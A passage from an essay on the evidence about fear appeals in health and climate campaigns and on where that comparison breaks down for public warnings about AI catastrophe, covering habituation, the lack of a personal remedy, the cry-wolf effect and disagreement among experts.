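The last category is the closest to AI, and its effect is close to zero. This may be partly because one person can't stop climate change, whereas anyone can have a mole checked. Being able to act doesn't seem to be enough, though, since messages about driving and flossing did little better, and drivers can slow down and anyone can floss. Perhaps people also need to think the danger is new or large enough to be worth the trouble.

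Most of these studies measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw frightening pictures and text about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a version without them.

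Researchers also often don't check whether a fear appeal frightens anyone, and only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed included a measure of fear. Their review shows that describing a danger tends to persuade people, but it is weaker evidence that fear causes the persuasion. Most of these studies could not have detected habituation that made a message less frightening but no less persuasive.

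### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who get tornado warnings have usually seen what a tornado can do, but nobody has seen an AI kill large numbers of people. Familiarity can therefore influence belief more, because readers have no experience to check a repeated headline against. For the same reason, a first real disaster should be unusually persuasive. Events may matter less once opinions have settled. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about recent wildfires, floods and melting glaciers, and the answers had no significant relationship with changes in how serious they thought climate change was. By contrast, the story of the Hugging Face attack shook many people in the focus groups on AI.

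Warnings about AI may differ most from health campaigns in that they offer no personal remedy. A story about tetanus can end by telling readers to get a vaccine. The September 2026 searches for water purification tablets and stone tools suggest that some people were looking for a remedy of their own, though neither item would be much use if AI killed everyone. Readers can write to a representative or vote for a safety law, but the evidence on fear appeals suggests that they would first need to believe the law would work, and a warning that ends by calling AI unstoppable gives them little reason to believe that.

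Pointing out a reader's own part in a problem may not help either. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, telling people the size of their carbon footprint, a strategy popular with environmental agencies, did not change their behaviour.

Acting on a warning about AI would also be more disruptive than acting on a tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so it can be sensible even when three warnings in four are false. Slowing AI development would be a far greater burden on companies and their customers, so they would resent a false alarm more. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger for AI than for tornadoes if governments acted on a warning that people later judged to be wrong.

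Expert disagreement also makes AI harder to compare with climate change or tetanus. One exercise in the 63-country study presented the scientific consensus on climate change, and it was among the five that seemed to increase tree planting after the adjustment for time. Journalists can't honestly report a similar consensus about AI, because well-known researchers put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from almost nothing to near certainty. Readers tired of the warnings can always find a famous scientist who says they needn't worry, and they might be right to believe that scientist.
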